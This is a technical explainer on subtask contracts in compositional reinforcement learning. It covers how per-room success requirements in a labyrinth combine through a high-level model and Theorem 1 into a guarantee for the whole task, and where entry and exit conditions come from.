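# Deriving subtask contracts from a task specification in compositional reinforcement learning

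## What is a subtask contract?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Compositional reinforcement learning splits a long task into subtasks, trains a separate controller for each, and runs the controllers one after another. A subtask contract specifies the situations from which a subtask may start, the situations in which it counts as finished, a time limit, and the minimum success probability required of its controller.

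Subtask contracts are meant to provide a guarantee for the whole task. If a robot must reach a goal with probability at least 0.95, a designer can translate that number into requirements on the parts, then train and test each part separately. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) developed this approach for agents that always know exactly what situation they are in. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extended it to agents with a limited view, and *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extended it to teams. The name "contract" comes from the 2026 paper; the earlier term was "subtask specification".

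### The labyrinth, and the vocabulary it needs

The running example is a labyrinth. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom left corner. Some rooms contain lava, and the attempt fails if the agent touches it. The shortest route goes straight down through the lava rooms, and a longer one goes around them. The task specification, meaning the requirement on the whole task, is to reach the goal safely with probability at least 0.95. Neary and colleagues divide the task into twelve subtasks, each of which is to cross one room.

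Mathematically, the labyrinth is a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the grid version of the labyrinth, each of the 1,600 states consists of the agent's position and the direction it faces. An *action* is a move the agent can make, and here the actions are turn left, turn right and go forward. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, for every state and action. In the labyrinth, each action has a 10% chance of failing and producing the result of one of the others instead. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the agent's earlier history.

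A *policy* is a rule for acting. In the simplest case, it assigns a probability $\pi(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The labyrinth's policies are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Learning adjusts a network in response to a *reward*, a number that the designer attaches to events. For a room in the grid labyrinth, the reward is 1 when the agent first reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are "model-free", which means that they search for a policy with high expected total reward without working out the transition probabilities.

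Because actions sometimes fail, the same policy will cross a room on one attempt and end in the lava on the next. What one can ask for is a probability. Fix a policy $\pi$, a starting state $s$ and a target set of states $F$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge F \mid \pi)$$

is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ and following $\pi$ eventually reaches some state in $F$; the diamond stands for "eventually". With a time limit of $T$ steps it becomes $\mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T} F \mid \pi)$, the probability of getting there in at most $T$ steps. Requirements of this kind are called reachability requirements.

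Reachability covers much more than navigation. For example, if the state also records whether the agent has the key, "fetch the key, then go to the door" becomes a requirement to reach any state in which the agent is at the door with the key. Neary and colleagues note that requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can become reachability requirements in the same way, by enlarging the decision process.

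Under partial observability, the agent receives only observations, such as a 140-by-140-pixel image of its immediate surroundings, and its policy chooses actions based on the history of observations and past actions. The contract still refers to true states, so the agent may not be able to tell when it has reached an exit. Neary and colleagues therefore assume that some mechanism stops the subtask at that moment.

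### One room's contract, written out

Subtask 4 is the crossing of the upper lava room. Its contract has four parts:

- Entry conditions $\mathcal{I}_4$: a finite set of grid states (positions with directions) where the agent comes into the room.
- Exit conditions $\mathcal{F}_4$: a finite set of grid states at the room's exit.
- Time limit $T_4$: a whole number of steps, say 100 for the sake of illustration.
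- Required probability $p_4$: 0.97.

A policy $\pi_4$ satisfies the contract if

$$\mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T_4} \mathcal{F}_4 \mid \pi_4) \geq 0.97 \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{I}_4.$$

The general form is the same with $c$ in place of 4.

The contract must hold for every entry state, so a high average success probability is not enough. Suppose the entry set had just two states, one facing the exit and one facing a wall, and a policy succeeded with probability 0.995 from the first and 0.95 from the second. Its average is 0.9725, above the required 0.97, but it breaks the contract because it falls short from the second state. The contract is this strict because whatever ran before subtask 4 may end in either state, and nobody knows in advance how often it will end in the one facing the wall.

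The time limit is there so that the whole system finishes in finite time. An agent that wanders the room until step 100 has failed, just as if it had touched the lava. Lava isn't listed in the four parts and doesn't need to be, because touching it ends the attempt before the agent can reach the exit. A policy with a 0.97 chance of reaching the exit therefore touches lava at most 3% of the time. The policy can otherwise take any path through the room, such as hugging the wall or cutting the corner, and it may come from any learning algorithm.

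Neary and colleagues also built a version in which the agent rolls a ball by pushing it with small forces. A state there is four real numbers, two for position and two for velocity, so the entry and exit sets are regions rather than lists of states. The ball must be within 0.5 m of a fixed point and moving at no more than 0.5 m/s. The speed limit matters because a ball that reaches the exit too fast would start the next policy in a state it has never had to handle.

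The number 0.97 is calculated from the 0.95 for the whole labyrinth rather than chosen by hand, and it can change during training.

### How a contract differs from a reward, an option and an assume/guarantee contract

A reward is a signal to maximise and, unlike a contract, includes no threshold. With a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, the expected sum of rewards over the time limit equals the probability of success, so maximising one maximises the other. But the maximum may still be below the contract's threshold. In the lava room, training stalled at an estimated success rate of 0.88, which is too low for a contract that requires 0.97.

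In practice the reward often isn't the success probability either. The training algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, which makes a quick crossing worth more than a slow one even when both beat the time limit. In the ball version, a single reward at the exit was too sparse for learning, so in 2021 Neary and colleagues added a penalty at every step for distance from the exit, a bonus of 100 for arriving and a penalty of 10,000 for touching lava. In 2023 Neary and colleagues reduced the arrival bonus and the lava penalty to 1 each but kept the same entry and exit regions. Designers can change the reward to help the learner without changing the test that the finished policy has to pass.

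The closer relative is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a reusable piece of behaviour with three parts: a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Neary and colleagues define their subtasks within this framework, and the entry set, exit set and time limit come almost directly from it. Options have no required probability of success, so an option that crosses the lava room one time in ten is still valid. Methods that learn with options and similar hierarchies usually aim for a high total reward. They typically learn the rule for choosing the next piece without building an explicit model of how the pieces fit together, so they have no use for a required probability.

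In systems engineering, "contract" has a broader meaning. Under an assume/guarantee contract, a component must deliver a stated guarantee provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions, and the builder decides how the component does so. Klukas and Neary present their contracts as a case of the general theory that Benveniste and colleagues published in 2018. In a subtask contract, the assumption is that the agent starts in the entry set, and the guarantee is that it reaches the exit set in time with probability at least $p_c$.

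The general theory allows components that run at the same time, such as a pump and its valve controller, in which case each side's assumptions concern what the other does throughout the run. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi et al., 2024) applied the idea to learning with components that evolve in parallel. Subtasks in the labyrinth instead run one after another, and only a state passes from one to the next, so a set of states is enough to express the assumption.

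This holds even for Klukas and Neary's multi-agent teams. In one of their examples, a king, a rook and a knight have to press pressure plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne. Their contracts also include a small state machine that tracks the team's progress and a rule for which subtask comes next. But only one subtask is under way at any time, and the agents not involved in it follow an idle policy that, by assumption, doesn't disturb the others. Klukas and Neary leave running independent contracts concurrently to future work. As in 2021, a contract is satisfied if the worst success probability over the entry set, within the time limit, is at least the required probability.

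### Why not check a single policy for the whole task?

A single policy could in principle learn the whole labyrinth end to end, but it would be hard to check. Many model-free algorithms return only the policy and an estimated value function, which predicts how much reward to expect from each state. Neary and colleagues call such systems opaque for the purposes of verification, and add that large observation and action spaces and complicated rewards make the problem worse.

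I would put the problem slightly differently.

In a labyrinth with one start state, a tester can get a decent estimate of an opaque policy's success rate by running the finished policy a few hundred times and counting the successes. But if the estimate is 0.90, the tester can't work out from it which room is responsible for the failures. More training may change the agent's behaviour everywhere, including in rooms it already crossed well. If someone rearranges the rooms, the old estimate no longer applies and the tester has to start again.

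Engineers of large systems have long dealt with this by turning a requirement on the system into requirements on its components, fixing the interfaces between them, and testing each component separately. Subtask contracts apply this modular approach to learned policies, and anyone designing a method based on them has to answer three questions.

One choice is which subtasks to use, including where to put their entry and exit sets and how long to allow. Neary and colleagues take these as given. They may come from a designer, from what existing equipment can already do, or from features of the environment such as doorways. This assumes a lot, because a contract is impossible to satisfy if its entry set contains even one state from which the subtask can't be completed in the time allowed.

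Deriving the contracts also means choosing a required probability for each subtask. If a route passes through four rooms and each has a required probability of 0.95, the guarantee for the whole route is only $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, so each room's requirement must be higher than the route's. Requiring the same probability in every room is also a poor choice when one room is full of lava and another is empty.

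The last question is what follows for the whole task if every policy meets its contract. Neary and colleagues answer it by computing the overall success probability in a high-level model, a small Markov decision process whose actions are the subtasks. That probability is useful only if the real system is guaranteed to do at least as well as the model.

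## How do subtask contracts add up to a guarantee for the whole task?

The high-level model of the labyrinth has about a dozen states, compared with 1,600 in the grid, so planning is easy. Once every subtask has a success probability, standard algorithms for Markov decision processes find the best route through the rooms and the probability that it reaches the goal. Applying this result to the labyrinth itself requires justification.

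### Building the high-level model

Neary and colleagues build the model from the entry sets, the exit sets, the start state $s_I$ and the target set $\mathcal{F}_{targ}$, before any policy exists.

The first step is to group the environment's states. Two states go into the same group if exactly the same subtasks can start from both and the target set contains both or neither. Each group becomes one high-level state, written $\tilde{s}$. For instance, the labyrinth's start state is in the entry sets of both the first subtask on the lava route and the first subtask on the route around the lava, so either route can be chosen from its high-level state.

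Most grid states, such as a cell in the middle of a room, lie in no entry set. All of these except the target states form a single failure state, $\tilde{s}_\times$. The high-level model only covers the moments when one subtask has ended and another could begin, so an agent fails by stopping in one of these states, where it has no next subtask, and not by passing through. The target set forms the goal state, $\tilde{s}_g$.

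The actions of the model are the subtasks. Because the groups follow the entry sets, a subtask is available either from every state in a group or from none of them. Choosing subtask $c$ has two possible outcomes:

$$\tilde{P}(\tilde{s}, c, \tilde{s}') = \begin{cases} p_c & \text{if } \tilde{s}' = \mathrm{succ}(c) \\ 1 - p_c & \text{if } \tilde{s}' = \tilde{s}_\times \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

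Here $\mathrm{succ}(c)$, the successor, is the high-level state that contains the exit set of $c$. Touching lava and running out of time both lead to the failure state, and nothing leads out of it. (What a deployed system should do after a failure is a separate design question.)

The probabilities $p_c$ are unknown before training, so the model is a *parametric* Markov decision process, one in which some transition probabilities are variables. If a designer fills them in with the probabilities the contracts require, the model gives the success probability that the contracts guarantee for the whole task. Filling them in with estimated success rates instead gives a prediction for the current policies.

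Giving each subtask a single number is a simplification, since the true chance of crossing a room may differ between entry states. Neary and colleagues accept the loss of detail because it keeps planning tractable.

A high-level policy $\mu$ assigns a probability $\mu(\tilde{s}, c)$ to each subtask $c$ available in each high-level state $\tilde{s}$. In the labyrinth, the system looks up which group of states the agent is in and picks the next subtask accordingly. This works even under partial observability, where the agent sees only a small image of its surroundings and may not know its true state, because $\mu$ depends only on the group. If subtask 4 has just succeeded, the agent is in $\mathrm{succ}(4)$, whatever its exact state.

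### Why exit sets and entry sets must match

This argument relies on each subtask having just one successor, which may not hold. Suppose a room's exit set has two states, $a$ and $b$, and the next subtask can start from $a$ but not from $b$. The room's policy reaches $a$ with probability 0.90 and $b$ with probability 0.08, so it meets a contract that requires reaching the exit set with probability 0.98. If the next subtask succeeds with probability 0.99, the model gives a probability of $0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.97$ that both subtasks succeed. The actual probability is $0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$, because the agent gets stuck whenever it exits at $b$.

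Neary and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the whole collection of subtasks, which they call *composability*. For every pair of subtasks $i$ and $j$, either

$$\mathcal{F}_i \subseteq \mathcal{I}_j \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{F}_i \cap \mathcal{I}_j = \emptyset.$$

Each exit set lies either wholly inside or wholly outside each entry set, so the same subtasks are available next wherever in its exit set a subtask ends. The whole exit set therefore falls into one group. A similar condition for the goal requires each exit set to either equal the target set or share no states with it. This rules out subtasks whose completion would finish the task only some of the time.

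In the example, a designer could restore composability by adding $b$ to the next subtask's entry set or by removing $b$ from the room's exit set. Either change makes one of the contracts harder to meet.

Klukas and Neary get the same property by construction. A state machine tracks the team's progress, and the entry set for each stage of the task is the union of the goal sets of all the subtasks that can lead to it (plus the start state, for the first stage). Every exit state is therefore a valid entry state for the next stage. Their paper uses "composable" in a different sense, calling two contracts composable if they cover no subtask in common.

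### Theorem 1 and its proof

The result that connects the model to the environment is Theorem 1 in both the 2021 and the 2023 paper. Take a composable collection of subtasks $c_1, \dots, c_k$ in an environment $M$, the high-level model $\tilde{M}$ built from them, and any high-level policy $\mu$. If every subtask $c$ and every entry state $s \in \mathcal{I}_c$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}^{s}_{M}(\lozenge_{\leq T_c} \mathcal{F}_c \mid \pi_c) \geq p_c,$$

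then

$$\mathbb{P}^{s_I}_{M}(\lozenge \mathcal{F}_{targ} \mid \mu, \pi_{c_1}, \dots, \pi_{c_k}) \geq \mathbb{P}^{\tilde{s}_I}_{\tilde{M}}(\lozenge \tilde{s}_g \mid \mu).$$

The left side is the probability that the real system reaches its target, and the right side is the probability that the model reaches its goal state. If every contract holds and a route in the model reaches the goal state with probability 0.95, the real system reaches its target with probability at least 0.95.

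The guarantee requires every subtask to meet its contract, but any policy satisfies a required probability of 0. After 600,000 training steps in the grid labyrinth, seven of the eight subtasks off the lava route had a required probability of 0.

The proof compares one route at a time. A path through the model is a sequence $\tilde{s}_0 c_0 \tilde{s}_1 c_1 \dots \tilde{s}_m$ of high-level states and the subtasks chosen in them. A path that avoids the failure state has probability

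$$q_m = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \mu(\tilde{s}_i, c_i)\, p_{c_i},$$

which is the chance of choosing each subtask times the chance that it succeeds. The model's probability of reaching the goal is the sum of these products over all paths that end there.

Many different runs of the real system correspond to one path. For example, the agent may take 15 or 40 steps to cross a room, and may leave it facing either way. Let $Q_m$ be the probability that the real system chooses the path's subtasks in order and completes each one within its time limit. The main step of the proof is to show, by induction on the number of subtasks, that $Q_m \geq q_m$ for every path.

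With no subtasks, the path is just the start, where both the model and the real system begin with probability 1, so $Q_0 = q_0 = 1$.

Now suppose the claim holds for the first $l$ subtasks, so that $Q_l \geq q_l$. The agent has completed them and stands somewhere in the group $\tilde{s}_l$. Let $\alpha(s)$ be the probability that it stands in state $s$, given that everything so far has followed the path, and let $r_l(s)$ be the probability that the policy for $c_l$, started in $s$, completes its subtask in time. Then

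$$Q_{l+1} = Q_l\, \mu(\tilde{s}_l, c_l) \sum_{s \in \tilde{s}_l} \alpha(s)\, r_l(s).$$

The factor $\mu(\tilde{s}_l, c_l)$ is the same for every state in the group, so it stands outside the sum. Subtask $c_l$ is available in this group, which means that every state in the group is one of its entry states, and the contract therefore makes each $r_l(s)$ at least $p_{c_l}$. The weights $\alpha(s)$ add up to 1, and a weighted average of numbers that are all at least $p_{c_l}$ is itself at least $p_{c_l}$. Hence

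$$Q_{l+1} \geq Q_l\, \mu(\tilde{s}_l, c_l)\, p_{c_l} \geq q_l\, \mu(\tilde{s}_l, c_l)\, p_{c_l} = q_{l+1}.$$

By composability, an agent that has just completed $c_l$ is in $\tilde{s}_{l+1}$, so the same step applies again. (The published proof counts arrival anywhere in $\tilde{s}_{l+1}$. Counting arrival in the exit set, as here, is enough.)

A run of the real system follows only one sequence of subtasks, so the path probabilities $Q_m$ can be added without double counting. Every run counted in them ends in the target set, so the real probability of success is at least the sum of the $Q_m$. That sum is at least the sum of the $q_m$, which is the model's probability of reaching the goal.

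The distribution $\alpha$ appears in the proof but not in the final guarantee, so using the guarantee doesn't require knowing where in its exit set a policy tends to finish.

The subtasks' time limits add up to a time limit for the whole path. If a path has five subtasks with a limit of 100 steps each, the guarantee is for finishing it within 500 steps.

### Why the subtasks need not be independent

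Multiplying the subtasks' success probabilities doesn't require assuming that they are independent. The probability that two subtasks both succeed is the probability that the first succeeds times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. The second subtask's contract bounds this conditional probability because it holds from every state in which the first subtask can leave the agent.

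Suppose a building's floor is wet one day in ten and stays wet all day. The state records whether the floor is wet, and every entry set includes both wet and dry versions of each position. Each of five policies always crosses its room when the floor is dry and crosses it with probability 0.9 when the floor is wet. The successes are strongly dependent, since a failure in any room means the floor is wet that day.

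Theorem 1 still applies. Each contract can require a success probability of at most 0.9, the worst case, so the bound for the whole route is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The actual success probability equals this bound on a wet day and averages $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.59 \approx 0.96$ over all days.

### What the proof takes for granted

The induction step uses the contract at whatever state the agent occupies, so the bound has to hold from every entry state. A designer can therefore retrain the policy for one room without invalidating the test of the next room's policy, even if the agent now leaves the first room in a different place.

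Other two-level methods have to deal with the arrival states explicitly. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), an agent crosses rooms while avoiding moving adversaries, whose starting positions follow an arbitrary rule during training. In the assembled system, those positions depend on what happened before the agent entered the room, so their distribution is unknown during training. The method estimates it afterwards by running the trained policies in random order through the larger environment and fitting a neural network to the results. There is a trade-off between requiring success from every entry state and requiring it only on average, but the proof of Theorem 1 relies on the stricter requirement.

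Neary and colleagues don't quite establish the worst-case subtask success rates that Theorem 1 assumes. They estimate a subtask's success rate by running its policy 300 times from randomly drawn entry states, which measures the average over the entry set rather than the worst case. Under the heading "Empirical Validation of Theorem 1", they then compare the model's predicted success rate for the whole labyrinth with the measured rate, and the two curves match closely. The match is good evidence that the model predicts well, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the theorem would also hold if the measured curve were far above the prediction, and they did not check its premise for each entry state.

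The proof also requires each subtask to end as soon as the agent reaches the exit set, which under partial observability depends on a detector. If the detector misses an arrival, the policy keeps running and may time out. Such timeouts count as failures when the policy is tested with the detector, so the contract can account for them. If the detector fires too early, the next policy starts outside its entry set, where its contract doesn't apply, and the induction fails at that step.

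Memory can also invalidate the guarantee for the whole task. Under partial observability, a policy may base its actions on past observations, and in the 2023 proof each policy uses only the history since its own subtask began. If a policy's internal memory persists from room to room, testing it from a fresh start in the lava room measures its success probability with an empty memory, but in the full labyrinth it would enter that room with memory from earlier rooms. Resetting the memory at the start of each subtask solves the problem. The image-based policies in the labyrinth had no recurrent memory, so they needed no reset.

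Finally, the theorem's premises and conclusion refer to the same environment $M$. If the chance that an action fails rises from 10% to 15% after testing, the contracts that depend on it are no longer guaranteed to hold. The arrangement of the rooms, however, can change freely. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them in turn. The first needed three policies and 150,000 training steps. In the second, the system reused two of those policies and trained one new one. The fourth needed no new policies, and the high-level model gave a success probability above the required 0.95 before the system had taken any steps there.

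To allow this reuse, each policy observes the ball's position relative to the entry point of its own room instead of the start of the labyrinth, so a room is the same learning problem wherever it sits.

### The same argument for teams

Klukas and Neary's central composition result, Proposition 3.11, covers less than Theorem 1. If two groups of policies don't overlap and each satisfies its own contract, then together they satisfy both contracts. This follows directly from the definitions, because a contract's requirements apply subtask by subtask. The proposition doesn't yet give a probability for the whole team.

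The guarantee comes from a calculation over the state machine that tracks the team's progress. Each extra subtask multiplies the credit for completing the task by a discount factor, which is 0.99 in Chess-Maze, the example with the king, the rook and the knight. The contracts must achieve at least a fraction $p_{team}$ of $R^*$, the credit that the best plan would earn if nothing ever failed.

Klukas and Neary caution that this target is not a measured success rate for the team, but in their model it does imply a lower bound on the probability of completion. No plan can finish in fewer subtasks than the shortest one, so a completed attempt earns at most $R^*$. The expected credit is therefore at most $R^*$ times the probability of completion. If the expected credit is at least $p_{team} R^*$, the probability of completion must be at least $p_{team}$.

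The same induction extends the guarantee from the model to the real team if we also assume that idle agents don't affect the outcome. This holds in Chess-Maze because pieces may share a cell and an idle piece stays on its pressure plate. If pieces could block each other, a corridor that was open when a policy was tested might have a rook in it when the team runs the full task.

### Why the real system can beat the bound

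Theorem 1 holds with equality when every policy succeeds with probability exactly $p_c$ from each of its entry states. Any slack comes from policies that do better than $p_c$ from the states where they actually start.

One source of slack in the guarantee is a policy that exceeds its requirement. Five contracts at 0.99 guarantee that the route succeeds with probability at least 0.951, but if each policy succeeds with probability 0.995, the route succeeds with probability 0.975. A tester can tighten the guarantee by raising $p_c$ to the level the tests support.

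The worst case is harder to address. If a policy is weak from one corner of its entry set, the contract must use the success probability from that corner, even if the previous policy almost never leaves the agent there. The five wet rooms are an extreme example, with a bound of 0.59 and an average of 0.96. The gap also accumulates along a route, because the model uses the worst entry state in every room.

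Reaching the exit one step late counts as failure both in the model and in the real system the theorem describes, because that system stops at a timeout. Timeouts therefore add no slack to the guarantee. A system that continued after a timeout could do better, but the theorem does not cover it.

### How failures compound along a chain

In the grid labyrinth, the route that finally met the specification avoids the lava and uses five subtasks, each required to succeed with probability 0.99. The model gives $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$, just above the 0.95 that the task requires. Fifty subtasks with the same requirement would give $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$.

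| Subtasks in the chain | Guarantee if each has 0.99 | Required from each for 0.95 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.9898 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.9949 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.9974 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.9990 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.9995 |

Adding up the allowed failure probabilities gives a quick estimate of the loss. Five subtasks that may each fail 1% of the time fail at most 5% of the time between them. For long chains the sum is too high (50% for fifty subtasks, when the product gives 39.5%), but it never understates the risk. The sum also shows how a designer can divide a failure allowance unevenly. For example, a route with a 5% allowance could give 3% to one dangerous room and share the remaining 2% among the others.

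In Chess-Maze, the learned team's final plan lists six events, with estimated success rates of 0.99, 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. Their product is 0.96, ignoring the discount. The only direct evidence for the whole team is one completed run, so the 0.96 depends almost entirely on the tests of the parts.

Splitting a room into two subtasks doesn't in itself make crossing it more likely to fail, although the table might suggest using as few subtasks as possible. If one policy crosses the whole room with probability 0.99, two policies that each cross half might each succeed with probability 0.995, and the product is still about 0.99. Testing does become harder, because each half must now have a failure rate of at most 0.5% instead of 1%, and smaller failure rates take more test runs to establish. Each split also creates another entry set over which the bound must use the worst case.

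## Where do the entry and exit conditions come from?

Theorem 1 holds for any composable collection of subtasks, including a badly chosen one. If there is even one entry state from which a subtask can't succeed, the guarantee for every route through that subtask is 0. More training won't help, so a person or a program has to change the entry and exit conditions.

### One doorway, three exit sets

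Take two rooms joined by a doorway five cells wide, with lava just behind the leftmost cell. The first subtask ends in the doorway and the second starts there. Suppose the best policies a learner can find have these success probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Doorway cells in the exit set | First subtask | Second subtask, from its worst entry cell | Guarantee for both |
|---|---|---|---|
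| All five | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.921 |
| The four away from the lava | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| Only the middle one | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.935 |

With the wide set, the first policy can leave the room anywhere, but the second has to work even when it starts beside the lava. The second policy always starts safely if the exit is a single cell, but the first then has to reach that exact cell, and recovering from a slip near the end can take more steps than the time limit allows.

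The conflict is general. Let $F$ be the exit set of the first subtask and the entry set of the second, let $H$ be the second subtask's exit set, and cut $F$ down to a smaller set $F'$. For any policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$\mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T_1} F' \mid \pi_1) \leq \mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T_1} F \mid \pi_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \inf_{s \in F'} \mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T_2} H \mid \pi_2) \geq \inf_{s \in F} \mathbb{P}^s(\lozenge_{\leq T_2} H \mid \pi_2).$$

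Shrinking the region where one subtask ends and the next begins makes it no easier to reach, but the next subtask's worst-case probability of success stays the same or rises. The best boundary depends on how fast the probability of reaching the region and the next subtask's worst-case probability of success change as the region shrinks, which nobody knows before training.

### Conditions from a designer

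Neary and colleagues leave the choice of entry and exit conditions to the designer. Their training loop revises the required probabilities but not these conditions. If no required probabilities work, they suggest that the designer lower the overall requirement, allow more training or add subtasks.

Sets chosen this way are easy to reuse, as in the rearranged labyrinths, because they describe places in the environment rather than stages in one task. However, the designer has to guess which states a policy will be able to handle.

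### Conditions from a logical formula

A formula can supply the sets if each of its symbols stands for a set of states. SpectRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019, is built for this. Its basic ingredient is a predicate $b$, a condition that is true or false in each state, such as "within distance 1 of this point". Predicates can be joined with "and" and "or". A specification then has one of four forms, in which $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ stand for smaller specifications:

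- "achieve $b$" requires the agent to reach a state where $b$ is true.
- "$\phi_1$ ensuring $b$" requires the agent to satisfy $\phi_1$ while $b$ stays true throughout.
- "$\phi_1 ; \phi_2$" requires $\phi_1$ first and $\phi_2$ afterwards.
- "$\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$" requires at least one of the two.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, turn such formulas into subtasks. Their example is a building of nine rooms in a square. The agent starts in the bottom-left room and must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, then the top-right corner, without ever touching an obstacle. Writing $TL$, $BR$ and $TR$ for the corners and $\overline{O}$ for "not touching the obstacle", the formula is

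$$\big((\text{achieve } TL \text{ or achieve } BR)\,;\ \text{achieve } TR\big) \text{ ensuring } \overline{O}.$$

The translation produces an *abstract graph*, a directed acyclic graph in which each vertex $u$ has a region $\beta(u)$ of the state space and each edge has a set of safe runs. A run of the agent satisfies the graph if it visits, in order, the regions along some path from the initial vertex to a final vertex, and each stretch between consecutive regions belongs to the safe set of the edge between their vertices.

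The example's graph takes four steps to build.

1. Each "achieve" produces two vertices and an edge between them. The initial vertex carries the whole state space, and the final vertex carries the region where the predicate holds.
2. "Or" merges the initial vertices of two graphs. The result has one initial vertex with edges to $TL$ and $BR$, which are both final.
3. The semicolon removes the second graph's initial vertex and joins every final vertex of the first graph to whatever the removed vertex led to. This adds the edges $TL \to TR$ and $BR \to TR$ and leaves $TR$ as the only final vertex.
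4. "Ensuring" keeps the shape of the graph. It removes the obstacle states from every region except the initial one and removes the runs that touch the obstacle from every edge.

The resulting graph has four vertices and four edges, and each edge is a subtask. A subtask's entry set is the region at the edge's tail, and its exit set is the region at the edge's head. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove by induction on the formula that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the graph. The graph leaves out the time limit and the required probability, which a designer must still add to get a subtask contract.

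Exit and entry sets match automatically along a path because each edge ends in the region where the next begins. Regions of different vertices may overlap, even partially, which the composability rule of Neary and colleagues would forbid. The overlap causes no problems because the system records which vertex it has reached instead of inferring it from the agent's state. Some tasks also require this record. If the agent must go to the top-left corner and return, a policy that depends only on the current position can't determine whether to go up or down.

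The formula contains no information about walls. The graph above has an edge from the bottom-right to the top-right corner, although walls obstruct the direct path, and the problem becomes apparent only during training. Someone also has to define the predicates. For a robot arm that moves a block, Jothimurugan and colleagues use a sequence of four: near the block, holding it, lifted, and at the goal. The formula sets their order, but a person has to decide how close the arm must be to count as near the block.

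### Conditions from an automaton

Klukas and Neary begin with the state machine that tracks the team's progress, an automaton whose transitions are labelled with events. They also assume a labelling function $L$, which lists the events that hold in each environment state $s$ when the team is at stage $u$. The two together determine the sets. To trigger event $\alpha$ at stage $u$, a policy must reach the goal set

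$$G(u, \alpha) = \{ s \in S : \alpha \in L(u,s) \}.$$

The entry set of stage $u$ collects the goal sets of all transitions that lead into $u$:

$$I(u) = \bigcup_{v \xrightarrow{\alpha} u} G(v, \alpha),$$

with the start state added if $u$ is the first stage.

In the nine-room task, leaving the obstacle aside, stage 0 is the start, stage 1 follows a visit to $TL$, stage 2 follows a visit to $BR$, and stage $E$ is the end. The entry set $I(1)$ is the top-left corner and $I(2)$ is the bottom-right corner. A designer could also merge stages 1 and 2, since the remaining task is the same after either corner. The merged automaton accepts the same sequences of events, but the merged stage's entry set contains both corners, so a single policy must reach $TR$ from either one, including the one with walls in the way. Two automata for the same task can therefore give contracts of very different difficulty.

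The unmerged diagram contains the event "reach $TR$" twice, once from each corner. Klukas and Neary label each occurrence with its source stage, $TR_1$ and $TR_2$, so that different agents can handle them. In Chess-Maze, for example, the knight presses the yellow plate the first time and the rook the second time, and the rook needs no information about the first press.

Each labelled event also gets its own three-state automaton. The event is *armed* if the team may still need it later, *active* if it is available now, and *resolved* if the team can no longer need it. For $TR_1$, stage 0 is armed, stage 1 is active, and stages 2 and $E$ are resolved. The automaton for $TR_1$ changes state only on events that change this status, so $TR_2$ has no effect on it.

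| Stage | $TL$ | $BR$ | $TR_1$ | $TR_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | active | active | armed | armed |
| 1 | resolved | resolved | active | resolved |
| 2 | resolved | resolved | resolved | active |
| $E$ | resolved | resolved | resolved | resolved |

The small automata reproduce the original when they run side by side. Every stage except the last is the source of an event that is active only at that stage. No two rows of the table are therefore equal, so the combined statuses identify the stage. An event can fire only when its automaton is active, meaning the team is at the event's source stage, so the combination adds no transitions. Klukas and Neary prove this for any deterministic automaton with labelled events and a single accepting end state that the team can reach from every stage. Each agent can then follow its own events without tracking the whole task, and the designer doesn't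 have to search for a way to split the automaton.

When a small group of agents carries out an event, adjusting the entry and goal sets lets the group ignore its teammates. The goal set contains only the group states in which the event holds wherever the other agents are. The entry set contains every group state that is compatible with some arrangement of the other agents. Both changes make the contract harder to meet.

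### Conditions that a learner or a language model proposes

A learner can also find the sets itself. In skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, the agent works backwards from the goal. It learns a policy that reaches the goal and the set of states from which that policy is likely to succeed. This set becomes the target for the next policy the agent learns, and the process repeats until one of the sets covers the start state (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning). Exit and entry sets therefore match by construction. To turn such a set into a contract, a designer would have to replace "likely" with a specific success probability and test whether the policy achieves it.

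Other methods adjust the policies at the handover between them. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) points out that skill chaining finds workable handover states but doesn't control which of them the earlier policy ends in. T-STAR (2021) addresses this by training the earlier policy to end in states that resemble the later policy's usual starting states. This should raise the average success rate, but a contract also covers the rare cases where the earlier policy ends in a bad state.

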